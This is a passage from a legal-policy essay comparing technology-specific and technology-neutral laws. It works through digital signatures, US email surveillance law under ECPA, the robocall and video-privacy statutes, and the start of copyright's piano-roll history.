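A 2024 revision therefore requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. The wallet is an app that lets people prove who they are or show a document such as a driving licence. It must also let individuals make qualified signatures free of charge, at least for private purposes. Italy began offering a national wallet in its public-services app in late 2024, while Germany scheduled its launch for January 2027, just after the deadline. Using a wallet is voluntary, so people may not adopt it even where the state meets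 the deadline.

Estonia had already shown that a government can create demand for digital signatures. From 2002 it put keys and certificates on its compulsory identity cards, much as Windley later proposed for Utah's driving licences. Estonians use the cards to sign contracts, file taxes and vote. In the 2023 parliamentary election, just over half of voters cast their ballots online, each with a digital signature. But in 2017 researchers found a serious security flaw in the chips on about 750,000 cards, and the government had to suspend the certificates until their owners updated them.

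### Why Utah's scheme failed

Utah's rules were one obstacle to adoption, because licensed authorities had to pay for audits and guarantees, and consumers had little reason to accept unlimited liability. But licensing was optional, and digital signatures did no better in states without those rules. In early 2001, after E-SIGN had taken effect, Winn estimated that the number of internet contracts formed in reliance on certificates was "trivially small", and perhaps zero.

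The technology was mature enough to use. According to figures Winn cites, VeriSign, a leading seller of certificates, had installed more than 25,000 certificates on financial institutions' servers since 1998, but only about 345 for their users. The server certificates supported encrypted connections between websites and browsers, which rely on the same kind of cryptography but require almost no effort from the customer. Online shops relied on credit cards to manage fraud, and regular trading partners signed security agreements in advance.

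Utah's drafters expected strangers to make contracts online by checking each other's certificates, but few people wanted to do that. In *Legislating Market Winners*, Biddle (1997) argues that laws like Utah's wrote into statute a business model that the market would not have produced. Europe's experience supports his argument. The Directive did not require public-key cryptography, but its higher tier was designed around a similar business model and also attracted few users. Estonia succeeded with much the same technology because the state issued keys to everyone and gave people reasons to use them.

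Naming a specific technology therefore explains only part of the failure of Utah's Act. It made the Act useless once people chose other ways of signing, whereas UETA covered those methods without amendment. But naming a technology does not explain why people avoided digital signatures.

The case also gives little support to the fear that naming a technology in law locks it in. The Act let people sign in other ways, and they did. Lock-in might have been more likely if Utah had made digital signatures compulsory. The fear was reasonable in 1995, because companies held patents on the main cryptographic methods and could have profited from a legal preference. The Act's most lasting effect was on the state's own laws. The repeal bill, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20*, had to amend twelve other sections of the code, on subjects as varied as notaries, limited liability companies and controlled drugs.

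The Act's failure also did not prompt the quick review that Ohm expects of technology-specific laws. Utah adopted the technology-neutral UETA in 2000 but left the old Act in force for six more years. The delay did little harm, because by then people could rely on UETA instead.

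## Wiretaps and email in US surveillance law

Utah's signature law fell out of use before it was repealed, but US police still use the 1986 Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) to get a suspect's email from companies such as Google. Congress wrote the ECPA for people who dialled up a distant computer to collect their messages. If Ohm is right that lawmakers rethink a technology-specific law once the technology has changed, we would expect Congress to have rethought this one long ago.

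### From Olmstead to the Wiretap Act

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. To search a house, police normally need a warrant, which a judge issues only if they show probable cause, or good reason to expect evidence of a crime. In the 1920s federal agents tapped the telephone lines of Roy Olmstead, a Seattle bootlegger, without a warrant. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928) the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was not a search, because the agents had not entered the suspects' property or taken anything physical. The Amendment does not mention any device, but the majority tied it to physical entry, which was how officers searched when it was ratified in 1791.

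Chief Justice Taft added that Congress could protect telephone calls by statute. Congress did so in the Communications Act of 1934, under which nobody could "intercept any communication and divulge or publish" its contents without the sender's permission. Hosein and Palow, in *Modern Safeguards for Modern Surveillance* (2013), treat this ban as Congress's answer to *Olmstead*, although Congress took most of the wording from a 1927 radio statute. The ban was weak in practice because the Justice Department argued that agents could tap a line as long as nobody disclosed the contents outside the government.

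In 1967, the Supreme Court struck down a state eavesdropping law in *Berger v. New York*. *The Next Generation Communications Privacy Act* (Kerr, 2014) explains the Court's concern that a wiretap amounts to a series of searches on a single showing of probable cause, whereas an ordinary search is one limited intrusion. A few months later, in *Katz v. United States*, the Court abandoned the reasoning of *Olmstead*. FBI agents had fixed a microphone to the outside of a telephone booth to record a man placing bets, and the Court held that this was a search even though no one had entered the booth.

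Congress responded with the Wiretap Act of 1968, which made wiretap orders harder to get than search warrants. Investigators must show a special need, suspect one of a specified set of serious crimes and get approval from senior officials. While listening, they must practise "minimisation", which means trying not to record irrelevant conversations. An agent might stop listening, for example, when a suspect talks to his mother about her health. Other agents may learn what was said only if their work requires it.

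The Act's protection for calls covered only transmissions that carried a human voice, and only while they were in progress. Both limits suited telephone calls, which left no copy behind, but not computers. In the first federal computer crime case, a hacker complained that investigators had monitored him on the network he had broken into. An appeals court rejected the complaint in 1978, partly because his transmissions made no sound.

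Email exposed the second limit. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, described two kinds of electronic mail. Some companies printed messages and delivered them on paper, and these had the same protection as first-class letters. Other messages travelled by telephone line to a central computer and waited there until the recipient dialled in. Reading a waiting message was not interception, so the Wiretap Act did not apply. The Fourth Amendment might have, but the Supreme Court had held in the 1970s that people lose its protection for bank records and dialled numbers because they have given that information to a company. This rule, known as the third-party doctrine, left a gap in the legal protection of stored email.

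### The categories of 1986

Congress passed ECPA the following year. It extended the Wiretap Act to computer data in transit and required a court order for "pen registers", devices that record the numbers dialled from a telephone. Its most important part, the Stored Communications Act, covers messages and files held by a company and distinguishes two kinds of service.

An *electronic communication service*, such as an email provider, lets people send and receive messages. A *remote computing service* stores or processes data for its customers. Storage was expensive in 1986, so hospitals and banks often paid outside firms to do this work, and Congress wanted to protect the records sent to those firms.

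The same high cost explains the Act's 180-day cutoff. An email company had little reason to keep a message after the recipient downloaded it. A House committee reasoned that a message still on the server after six months was more like a business record held by a third party and deserved less protection than newer mail.

Suppose police were investigating Bob when Alice emailed him on 1 January 2009. Under the Wiretap Act and the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, the legal authority the police needed to obtain the email depended on where it was and how long it had been there.

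| Where the message was | How the law classified it | What police needed |
|---|---|---|
| On its way to Bob's email company | Communication in transit | A wiretap order |
| On the company's server until 30 June, unopened | In storage with an electronic communication service | A search warrant |
| On the server until 30 June, opened | Disputed | A warrant in some courts, a subpoena or lesser court order in others |
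| On the server from 1 July, the 181st day | Under the rules for a remote computing service | A subpoena or lesser court order with notice to Bob, or a warrant without notice |

A subpoena is a demand for evidence that officials can often issue without asking a judge, and the evidence need only be relevant to their inquiry. To get the court order, officials need "specific and articulable facts" showing that the message is likely relevant to a criminal investigation. This standard is higher than the one for a subpoena but lower than probable cause. Officials could also delay telling Bob.

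The dispute over opened mail arose because the Act protects messages in "electronic storage", a term that covers backup copies and temporary storage during delivery. The Justice Department thought that an email lost this status once Bob read it. On that view, Bob could weaken his protection by opening the message on 1 January. A federal appeals court in California disagreed in 2004, holding that a message left on the server could still be a backup.

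If Bob downloaded the email to a computer at home, police needed a warrant to search that computer, no matter how old the email was. In 1986 people usually downloaded their email, so the Act's weaker rules applied mostly to the few messages left with the provider. With webmail, people now leave years of correspondence there.

Kerr argues that cheap storage made the Act's structure "exactly backwards". Congress had treated live interception as the main threat, but an email account now holds far more than an agent could collect by listening for a month. The wiretap rules require minimisation, but the Stored Communications Act does not. Once investigators have a valid order for an account, the company hands over everything in it, and the Stored Communications Act does not stop them reading messages unrelated to the crime.

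### Warshak and the change in practice

A court was the first to fix the rule on old email. Steven Warshak ran an Ohio company that sold Enzyte, a supposed penis-enlargement pill, and the government suspected him of fraud. The government used a subpoena and a court order, but no warrant, to obtain about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider, and did not tell him for about a year.

In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government violated the Fourth Amendment by obtaining Warshak's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The judges compared the provider to a post office or telephone company, which carries private messages without acquiring a right to share them with the police. They declared the Stored Communications Act unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed the government to obtain such emails without a warrant. The court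 still let the prosecution keep the evidence because the agents had relied on the statute in good faith.

The decision bound courts in only four states, but it led Google, Microsoft and other large providers to insist on warrants nationwide for the contents of messages. The Justice Department also started to use warrants for email in criminal cases and made this its policy in 2013. That year a Department official told Congress there was no principled basis for treating an email differently once it was 180 days old.

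The statute did not change, and a policy is easier to reverse than a statute. Civil regulators also had a reason to defend the old rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, cannot obtain criminal search warrants, so a warrant requirement without exceptions would prevent it from demanding emails from providers.

### The bills that failed

Reformers had been asking Congress for a warrant rule since 2010. Their coalition included the American Civil Liberties Union, Google, Apple, Microsoft and AT&T. *Time for the ECPA to Get an ’80s-Style Remake* (DelBianco, 2015), written on behalf of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, claimed "extraordinary consensus" for reform. In April 2016, Fortune (2016) described the Email Privacy Act as "likely to become law". Two weeks later the House of Representatives passed it by 419 to 0.

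The bill then failed in the Senate. Some senators wanted to add new powers, including one that would let the FBI demand internet records without a judge's approval, and the sponsors withdrew the bill rather than accept them. The House passed it again in 2017, and it failed in the Senate again. Almost everyone agreed that the 180-day line was obsolete, but the bill was also a chance to bargain over other surveillance rules on which they disagreed.

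Members of both parties introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Email Privacy Act* (2026) in May. It would delete the 180-day wording and require a warrant for the contents of stored messages, whichever kind of service holds them, but it would keep the two categories from 1986. A Senate version followed in June, and at the end of August a bill-tracking page, PolicyRisk's *Email Privacy Act*, still listed it as introduced. Counsel Stack's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* shows that the law in force in mid-2026 still contained the 180-day wording.

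Some states acted sooner. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, California in 2015 extended its warrant requirement to emails, texts, remotely stored documents and data about communications. Utah's 2019 law covers electronic information in general. The Mercatus Center's *Considering a 21st-Century Approach to Warrant Requirements for Electronic Information* recommends Utah's approach because it doesn't depend on the type of data. These laws bind state and local police, but not the FBI.

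### Did ageing prompt a review?

ECPA's drafters expected the law to need an update after one or perhaps two decades, according to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026). Four decades later, its 180-day line seems to be strong evidence against Ohm's prediction.

Fourteen statutes amended this section of the law between 1988 and 2018, but none removed its line between older and newer email, so the line did not survive through neglect. The statutes dealt with telemarketing fraud, military courts and requests that conflict with foreign law, among other subjects. One of them, in 1994, raised the standard for the court orders that police could use to get older email.

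The best defence of the prediction is the longer history. Hosein and Palow describe courts and Congress taking turns, with Congress passing the 1934 Act after *Olmstead*, the 1968 Act after *Berger* and *Katz*, and the pen register rules of 1986 after the Supreme Court refused to protect dialled numbers. The change from the Wiretap Act of 1968 to ECPA fits Ohm's account especially well. Because the 1968 Act covered only voices, it did not apply to email, so Congress had to decide what protection email should have. It did so within 18 years, and only a year after its technical advisers had explained the problem. Had the 1968 Act protected "all communications in transit", Congress might have had less reason to think about stored ones.

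A defender of Ohm can add that ECPA is less technology-specific than it looks. It defines "electronic communication service" by function, so the term covered a dial-up mailbox in 1986 and covers Gmail now. The Act therefore never lapsed as a law about telephones would have. It continued to apply, but with worse results as storage became cheaper. On this view, the 180-day line survived because the language around it was too neutral.

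This defence is plausible, but it makes the prediction much narrower. A drafter cannot easily tell in advance whether a specific rule will fail to cover new technology, as the Wiretap Act did, or will keep applying and produce bad results. It would also be circular to call a rule specific only if it later failed to cover new technology. The number of days in the 1986 Act was as closely tied to its time as any rule in this field, yet it remained in force as it aged.

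Politics probably matters more than the wording. In 1986 the lack of protection for email was a problem for companies that wanted to sell email services. By the 2010s officials stood to lose a power they had long held, and *Warshak* and the providers' policies had already protected most users from the worst results. Congress had also closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. By 2013 Hosein and Palow thought lawmakers had lost interest in new safeguards, although the House votes suggest that many were interested but could not agree with the Senate on the rest of the package.

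Congress did rewrite one part of ECPA, the pen register rules. The 1986 version referred to numbers dialled on a "telephone line", which left it unclear whether the rules covered the internet. In 2001 the Patriot Act replaced this wording with "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information". Officials had already been applying the old rules to the internet, so the amendment mainly confirmed their practice.

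### A test without a technology

*Warshak* applied the constitutional test that Justice Harlan set out in *Katz* rather than relying on the statute's categories. Under that test, a search occurs when the government intrudes on an expectation of privacy that a person actually has and that society regards as reasonable. The test does not refer to any particular device, and courts have applied it to surveillance that Congress's statutes did not cover or barely restricted.

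In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents pointed a thermal imager at a house in Oregon and detected heat from the lamps of an indoor marijuana crop. ECPA did not apply because the scan involved no communications. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the scan was a search because it revealed details of a home that agents could otherwise have learned only by going in.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had used. They followed the Stored Communications Act, which required only the lesser court order for such records, as it did for other data about communications. The Court held, again by five to four, that collecting at least seven days of these records was a search and generally required a warrant. The Act had covered such records for decades, but its drafters had not foreseen that phones would produce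 a near-complete record of their owners' movements.

The test covers more than the statute does, but it is much harder to predict how courts will apply it. Judges used it in the 1970s to deny protection to bank records and dialled numbers, and in 2018 to protect location records held by phone companies. The majority in *Kyllo* also limited its ruling to devices "not in general public use". Anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone, so even this neutral test has produced a rule that depends on how common a technology is. In *Carpenter* the Court declined to say whether the police need a warrant for live tracking, or for a list of every phone that used a particular mast. Lower courts have since disagreed about such questions.

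Litigation is also slow. Brookings reports that more than nine years passed between the search and the Supreme Court's decision in *Kyllo*, and more than seven in *Carpenter*. And the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it may not stop a company from volunteering or selling location data to the police.

### Chatrie and geofence warrants

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court took up one of the open questions. A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia in May 2019, and witnesses thought he was talking on a mobile phone. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were in a certain area at a certain time.

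The warrant required Google to list, without owners' names, the phones that were within 150 metres of the credit union in the half-hour before and after the robbery. The police then narrowed the list and received two hours of movements for the remaining phones. They narrowed it again and received three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

Chatrie argued that the warrant was invalid. The government replied that it had not needed one, because he had chosen to turn on Google's Location History service and the police had looked at only two hours of data. In the lower courts, the trial judge had concluded that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. A divided three-judge appeals panel then ruled that no search had occurred, and the full appeals court split evenly on that question when it reheard the case.

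The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan's majority opinion treated the case as a stronger version of *Carpenter*. Location History placed a phone within about 20 metres and recorded its position about 720 times a day, compared with 101 for the records in *Carpenter*. The majority refused to set a minimum period, so obtaining even a short extract counts as a search. It also rejected the argument that users had given up their privacy, since Google repeatedly urged them to turn the service on and often warned that their devices would not work correctly without it.

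The majority compared the location data to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. This comparison supports the result in *Warshak*, but the Court was not deciding a case about email, and its reasoning leaves the 180-day rule in place.

According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the Court sent the case back without deciding whether this warrant was valid, or whether any geofence warrant could be. Two justices in the majority would have ruled it invalid because no judge supervised the narrowing of the list. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but considers the *Katz* test hopelessly indeterminate, and would replace it with a test of whether the data were Chatrie's "papers" or "effects". Justice Alito, dissenting, pointed out that Chatrie will probably gain nothing, because the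 police relied on a warrant in good faith.

Alito also objected that the Court had ruled on an obsolete procedure. While the case was pending, Google stopped keeping Location History on its servers and stored it on users' phones instead, so the same warrant would now produce nothing. But many other apps still collect location data. NC Criminal Law gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long it may keep location data.

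Legislators could answer the remaining questions in more detail than a court can. In March 2026, the website Lawfare published a set of proposals for ECPA's fortieth anniversary, which differ on how to draft the law. Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, asks for technology-neutral rules, so that police would face similar standards whether they collect data live or from storage, and whether a conversation is spoken or typed. Brookings reports that Jim Dempsey proposes a separate chapter on mobile phone location data, which would require a warrant even when the government buys the data.

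Ohm also proposed banning searches of whole databases for unknown suspects, with narrow exceptions, starting with geofence warrants. For these warrants, the proposal would keep the three-step procedure but add supervision by a judge and a limit on how many people the police may identify.

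## Robocalls and video rental records in US consumer law

Within five years of ECPA, Congress passed two more privacy laws designed around the devices of the time. The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 protects the records of people who rent videos, and the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts automated calls. Both Acts let people sue for a fixed sum without proving that they lost money, which suits class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The 1988 Act leaves room for new technology by covering video cassettes "or similar audio visual materials", whereas the 1991 Act describes one kind of dialling machine by how it works inside.

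### A machine that makes up numbers

The 1991 Act forbids calling a mobile phone with an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialler, unless the recipient has agreed or there is an emergency. As *Supreme Court Sides with Facebook and Limits Federal Robocall Ban* (Levenson, 2021) explains, the Act defines an autodialler as equipment with the capacity "to store or produce telephone numbers to be called ...", and to dial those numbers.

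A random number generator makes up telephone numbers by picking digits at random, while a sequential one counts upwards, for example from 555-0100 to 555-0101. A caller using either kind needs no list of customers. Congress worried that machines dialling these numbers would ring emergency lines by chance, or tie up every line in an organisation whose numbers ran in sequence.

Telemarketers later found it more profitable to call from lists than to dial at random, because they wasted fewer calls by ringing their own customers or people whose details they had bought. Many call centres used "predictive diallers", which ring several numbers from a list at once and pass whoever answers to the next free agent. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, acknowledged that lists had become far more cost-effective, but it still classed predictive diallers as autodiallers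 because they too dialled without human intervention. This in effect replaced a description of the mechanism with a functional definition.

The Supreme Court considered the definition in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid had no Facebook account, but Facebook kept texting him that someone was trying to log in to one. He couldn't get the messages to stop, so he sued. Facebook's system took his number from a database rather than generating it.

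The case depended on grammar. Duguid argued that the phrase about a number generator modified only "produce", so any machine that stored and dialled numbers was an autodialler. Facebook argued that it modified "store" as well. All nine justices ruled for Facebook. Justice Sotomayor's opinion relied on the comma before the phrase and on a rule, taken from a handbook co-written by Duguid's lawyer, Bryan Garner, that a phrase after a short list of verbs normally modifies all of them.

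Duguid's reading also had a practical flaw. Courthouse News quotes Sotomayor's warning that it "would capture virtually all modern cell phones", since they can store and dial numbers. Someone who set up automatic text replies might then owe $500 for each one. But Facebook's reading did not cover most of the equipment that marketers used. Duguid called number generators a "senescent technology", meaning one that would soon be out of date, and the Court replied that it could not update the Act by rewriting it.

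The British judges in *Quintavalle* were much more willing to apply a law beyond the old method it described, because Parliament had known of no other. Companies could already store customers' numbers in 1991, so it is easier to treat the American definition as a deliberate choice.

Levenson expected *Duguid* to reduce class actions significantly. Claimants' lawyers tried to get around it by arguing that it is enough for a generator to pick the order in which stored numbers are called. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2022 and held that the machine must generate the telephone numbers themselves. Congress did not change the definition when it passed a law against robocalls in 2019, and it has not done so since *Duguid*. This is further evidence against Ohm's prediction, because lawmakers did not replace the rule even after the named technology had largely fallen out of use.

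### Artificial voices

The Act separately restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", whatever machine dials the number. It defines neither "artificial" nor "prerecorded".

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received a call that used an AI clone of President Biden's voice to tell them to stay at home and "save your vote". The next month, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that such voices are "artificial" because no person is speaking the words. Callers who use them therefore need the recipient's prior consent and must state who is responsible for the call. Telemarketers must also offer a way to opt out of further calls. The agency ruled out any exception for AI systems that companies present as equivalent to a live agent.

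Extending existing law was easy in this case. Attorneys general from 26 states had supported the reading, and nobody who responded to the FCC's consultation opposed it. The drafters of 1991 could hardly have foreseen software that imitates a particular person from a short recording. Their wording covered such software because it describes what the listener hears without specifying what produces the sound.

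The wording still has limits. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a "voice" must be audible, so written texts do not contain one. *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026), from the same court, involved a text sent with a video message from Ivanka Trump. The majority held that the sender had not used a recorded voice to make the call, because the video played only if the recipient tapped it. One judge dissented.

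The FCC fined the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million under a different statute, which forbids callers to falsify the number that appears on the recipient's screen. It did not rely on the ruling on AI voices.

### McLaughlin and the meaning of "call"

The FCC's interpretations of the Act lost much of their legal force in June 2025. McLaughlin Chiropractic had sued the healthcare company McKesson in 2014 over unwanted fax advertisements, some sent to ordinary fax machines and others to online services that deliver faxes by email or through a website. Foley & Lardner's *The Supreme Court Reins in Agency Power Again* recounts that the FCC declared in 2019, in an unrelated matter, that an online fax service is not a "telephone facsimile machine". The trial judge felt bound by this declaration and rejected the claims about online faxes.

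That duty came from the Hobbs Act, which sends direct challenges to FCC orders to the appeals courts and sets a short deadline for bringing them. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Hobbs Act does not bind trial judges to the agency's reading in civil enforcement cases. They must interpret the statute themselves, while giving the agency's view what Justice Kavanaugh called "appropriate respect", according to Telecompetitor's *Supreme Court Weakens Influence of FCC on Lower Courts*. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that people who pass up the chance to challenge an order in advance should not be able to contest it later. *Loper Bright* had already ended deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes, and *McLaughlin* let trial judges also disagree with the legal interpretations in formal orders that nobody had challenged in time.

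The decision probably makes little difference to AI voices, since the ordinary meaning of "artificial" supports the FCC. It matters more for text messages. The agency had treated them as calls since 2003, and courts had mostly followed it. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, describes a "precedential cascade" in which each court cited the last one, and points out that the Supreme Court in *Duguid* only assumed that the Act covers texts.

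In *Howard*, the Ninth Circuit reconsidered the question without deferring to the FCC and reached the same answer. It defined a call as an attempt to communicate by telephone, which covers texts as well as voice calls. It also considered the Act's purpose of protecting privacy. A text usually makes the phone buzz or light up, so it interrupts people much as a ringing phone does.

Six months later, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, reached the opposite conclusion in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*. The claimants said the company had kept sending them advertisements for home sleep tests after they opted out. They sued under the Act's do-not-call provision, which allows people to sue if they receive more than one unlawful "telephone call" in a year.

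Troutman Pepper Locke's *Seventh Circuit Rules Text Messages Are Not “Telephone Calls” Under TCPA* (2026) explains the court's reasons. A 1991 dictionary defined a telephone as an instrument for reproducing sounds, and texts do not use that function. The Act also defines "telephone solicitation" to include a "telephone call or message", while the provision granting the right to sue refers only to calls. In 2018, when Congress wanted another part of the Act to cover texts, it named them in the statute.

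The argument from the word "message" is weaker than it looks, because Congress cannot have been contrasting calls with texts in 1991. The first text message was sent a year later, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Aren't Calls*. The 2018 amendment is better evidence, though Congress may only have wanted to remove a doubt.

Lawyers can reconcile the two decisions because they concern different parts of the Act, but the difference in wording is slight, since one of the provisions in *Howard* also refers to a "telephone call". For now, people in the three Seventh Circuit states cannot bring this federal claim over unwanted texts. The FCC can still enforce its do-not-call rules there, and WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) notes that the decision does not affect state laws, some of which explicitly cover texts.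 Elsewhere the question remains open. Fox Rothschild's *Courts Divided Over Whether Text Messages Are Telephone Calls Under TCPA* reports that an appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit and predicts that the Supreme Court will eventually take up the question. In October 2026, the property website Zillow sought dismissal of a class action on the day the claimant filed it, arguing that texts are not calls (Law360's *Zillow Seeks Dismissal Of Fresh TCPA Class Action Over Texts*).

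### Judge Bork's video rentals

The Video Privacy Protection Act was a response to a newspaper story about a judge's video rentals. In 1987 President Reagan nominated Robert Bork, a federal appeals judge, to the Supreme Court. A video shop clerk gave a *Washington City Paper* reporter a list of 146 films Bork had rented. The list mainly suggested a liking for James Bond and Alfred Hitchcock. Mark (2026), in *Does a video store privacy law apply online?*, says that the story did not contribute to the Senate's rejection of Bork. But it alarmed members of both parties, and Congress passed the Act a year later.

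The Act forbids a "video tape service provider" to knowingly disclose which videos an identifiable customer has requested or obtained, unless the customer consents or another exception applies. A provider is anyone in the business of renting, selling or delivering "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials".

In 2012 the streaming service Hulu argued that this definition covered only physical objects such as tapes and discs. A federal judge in California disagreed. She read "similar audio visual materials" as referring to the content, and thought Congress had wanted to keep people's viewing habits private whatever the format or business model. The open-ended phrase therefore covered streaming without an amendment to the Act.

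Congress did have to amend the Act's rule on consent. The original version required a customer's written consent at the time of the disclosure, which suited a shop but not a website that shares data continuously. Netflix lobbied for a change so that its American customers could show Facebook friends what they were watching. An amendment that became law in January 2013 lets people consent online to disclosures for up to two years. A Senate committee had added a warrant requirement for email to the same bill, but Congress removed it before passing the bill.

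Other words in the definition limit how broadly the phrase applies. Live broadcasts are excluded because they are not "prerecorded". In 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that a cinema does not rent, sell or deliver a film by showing it, so the Act does not stop cinemas from disclosing who bought tickets.

### Tracking pixels

Most recent lawsuits concern the Facebook pixel, also called the Meta pixel, a piece of code that website owners install to measure and target advertising. When someone who is logged in to Facebook opens a page with a video, the code makes their browser send Facebook the page's address, which often contains the video's title. The browser also sends a cookie (a small file it stores) containing the person's Facebook account number. Facebook can combine the two to learn which person watched which video.

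Few people now dispute that an online video is "similar" to a cassette, and companies instead contest the Act's other terms. Hulu won its case in 2015 because the claimants could not show that Hulu knew Facebook would combine the account number with the video's title. In May 2025 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that a disclosure identifies a viewer only if an ordinary person could identify the viewer from it. This test defeats most pixel claims because most people could not find a name in the pixel's code, even though Facebook can identify the viewer immediately. The test works for a clerk who hands a list of films to a reporter but fits badly when one computer sends data to another, a problem that the Act's phrase about "similar" materials does not address.

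*Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026), now before the Supreme Court, concerns the meaning of "consumer" in the Video Privacy Protection Act. Michael Salazar signed up for an online newsletter from 247Sports, a college sports website that Paramount owned, and watched videos on the site. He alleges that a tracking pixel on the site reported his viewing to Facebook without his consent. The Act's definition of "consumer" includes a "subscriber of goods or services from a video tape service provider". Salazar argues that a newsletter is one of the provider's services, while Paramount argues that only a subscription to audiovisual material counts.

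The Sixth Circuit accepted Paramount's argument, as the D.C. Circuit did in another case (Baker Botts' *Supreme Court to Take on Definition of Consumer Under VPPA*). The Second and Seventh Circuits had taken Salazar's view. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to resolve the disagreement, after declining two earlier requests to do so, according to Faegre Drinker's *From Blockbuster to Browser*.

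At the hearing on 14 October, Justice Kagan called the statute's language "relatively clear". She told Paramount's lawyer, Paul Clement, that companies could either get consent or "stop selling people's private information" (Kunzelman, 2026, *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*). Clement, who had also represented Facebook in *Duguid*, replied sarcastically that they could put everything behind a paywall. Justice Alito asked Salazar's lawyer why lower courts had dismissed so many of these claims.

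After the hearing, Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thought Salazar was ahead, but Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* reported that several justices feared a flood of lawsuits. The Court had not ruled by early December. A victory for Salazar would let more people sue, but would not decide whether the pixel's code identifies them.

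### Who benefited from the wording

Companies fight over single words in these laws because the damages can be large. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act allows up to $500 for each unlawful call, or three times as much if the caller broke the law deliberately. The Video Privacy Protection Act sets damages at $2,500 per person and adds lawyers' fees. A website that shared the viewing records of 100,000 subscribers could therefore face a claim for $250 million, even if none suffered measurable harm.

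Companies have paid large settlements under both Acts, but individuals have received little. In 2014 Capital One and several debt collectors agreed to pay $75.5 million over automated calls. People who filed a claim got about $35 each, and their lawyers got more than $15 million. Netflix agreed in 2012 to pay $9 million for keeping the viewing records of former customers. The people who brought the case received small awards, and the rest went to lawyers, costs and privacy organisations. The *Boston Globe* settled a pixel case for $5 million in 2023.

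In 2019 a jury found that the marketing company ViSalus had made 1,850,440 unlawful calls with a recorded voice. At $500 per call, the damages came to $925 million. An appeals court later told the trial judge to reconsider whether so large a sum was constitutional. The case did not depend on the definition of an autodialler, because the rule on recorded voices was enough to make the calls unlawful.

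For consumers, the open-ended phrase has worked better than the closed definition. Streaming services still need permission to disclose what a customer watches, whereas a company can now text people from a stored list without breaking the autodialler rule. But the gain is limited to video. If a news site sends Facebook a record of everything a reader does, the Video Privacy Protection Act may protect the titles of videos but not those of articles on the same page. Consumers might be better off with a general privacy statute, which Congress has not passed.

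Both kinds of wording have had mixed results for companies. *Duguid* gave them a clear rule, but only after thirty years of changing interpretations. The video law now affects businesses quite unlike video shops. The Retail Litigation Center, in *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026), objects to "abusive" lawsuits against retailers over ordinary videos that help customers shop. Kagan's answer, that a company can simply ask for consent, is reasonable for the future but does not help a retailer facing claims over past visits.

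Claimants' lawyers have earned fees under both Acts, because fixed damages multiplied by thousands of people make a case worth bringing even when the law is doubtful. The law firm Skadden (2026), which defends companies, wrote that do-not-call claims over texts had "flooded" the federal courts, years after *Duguid* ruled out most autodialler claims. A legislature worried about excessive litigation may therefore achieve more by changing the damages than by defining the technology more narrowly.

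Florida has tried a middle course. Its 2021 law on sales calls covered any automated system for the "selection or dialing" of telephone numbers, which included dialling from a list. After many lawsuits, the legislature changed "or" to "and" in 2023. It also barred people from suing over texts unless they have replied "STOP" and the sender is still texting them more than 15 days later. This lets a business correct a mistake before it owes anything. The rule would not protect a company that ignored such requests, as the claimants in *Steidinger* said Blackstone had done.

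## Copyright from piano rolls to AI training

In *Duguid*, the Supreme Court read a description of a machine closely and left any change to Congress. It had done the same in a 1908 copyright case about paper rolls for player pianos. That time, Congress changed the law. Congress has since written both broad copyright rules and narrow ones for particular machines, so the two kinds can be compared within one field.

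### Piano rolls

A player piano plays itself from a roll of paper with holes that determine which notes sound and when. By 1902 Americans had at least 70,000 of these instruments, and manufacturers made a million or more rolls that year. One manufacturer, the Apollo Company, sold rolls of two songs that belonged to the White-Smith Music Publishing Company. Whether manufacturers owed composers anything depended on whether a roll was a "copy" of the song.

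In *White-Smith v. Apollo* the Court held that a piano roll was not a copy of the composition. Justice Day defined a copy as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation", and musicians did not read rolls as they read sheet music. Justice Holmes agreed only because of earlier decisions. He thought that, in principle, anything that mechanically reproduced the same sounds ought to count as a copy. The statute therefore settled the question, but it was underinclusive on Holmes's view of what copyright is for.

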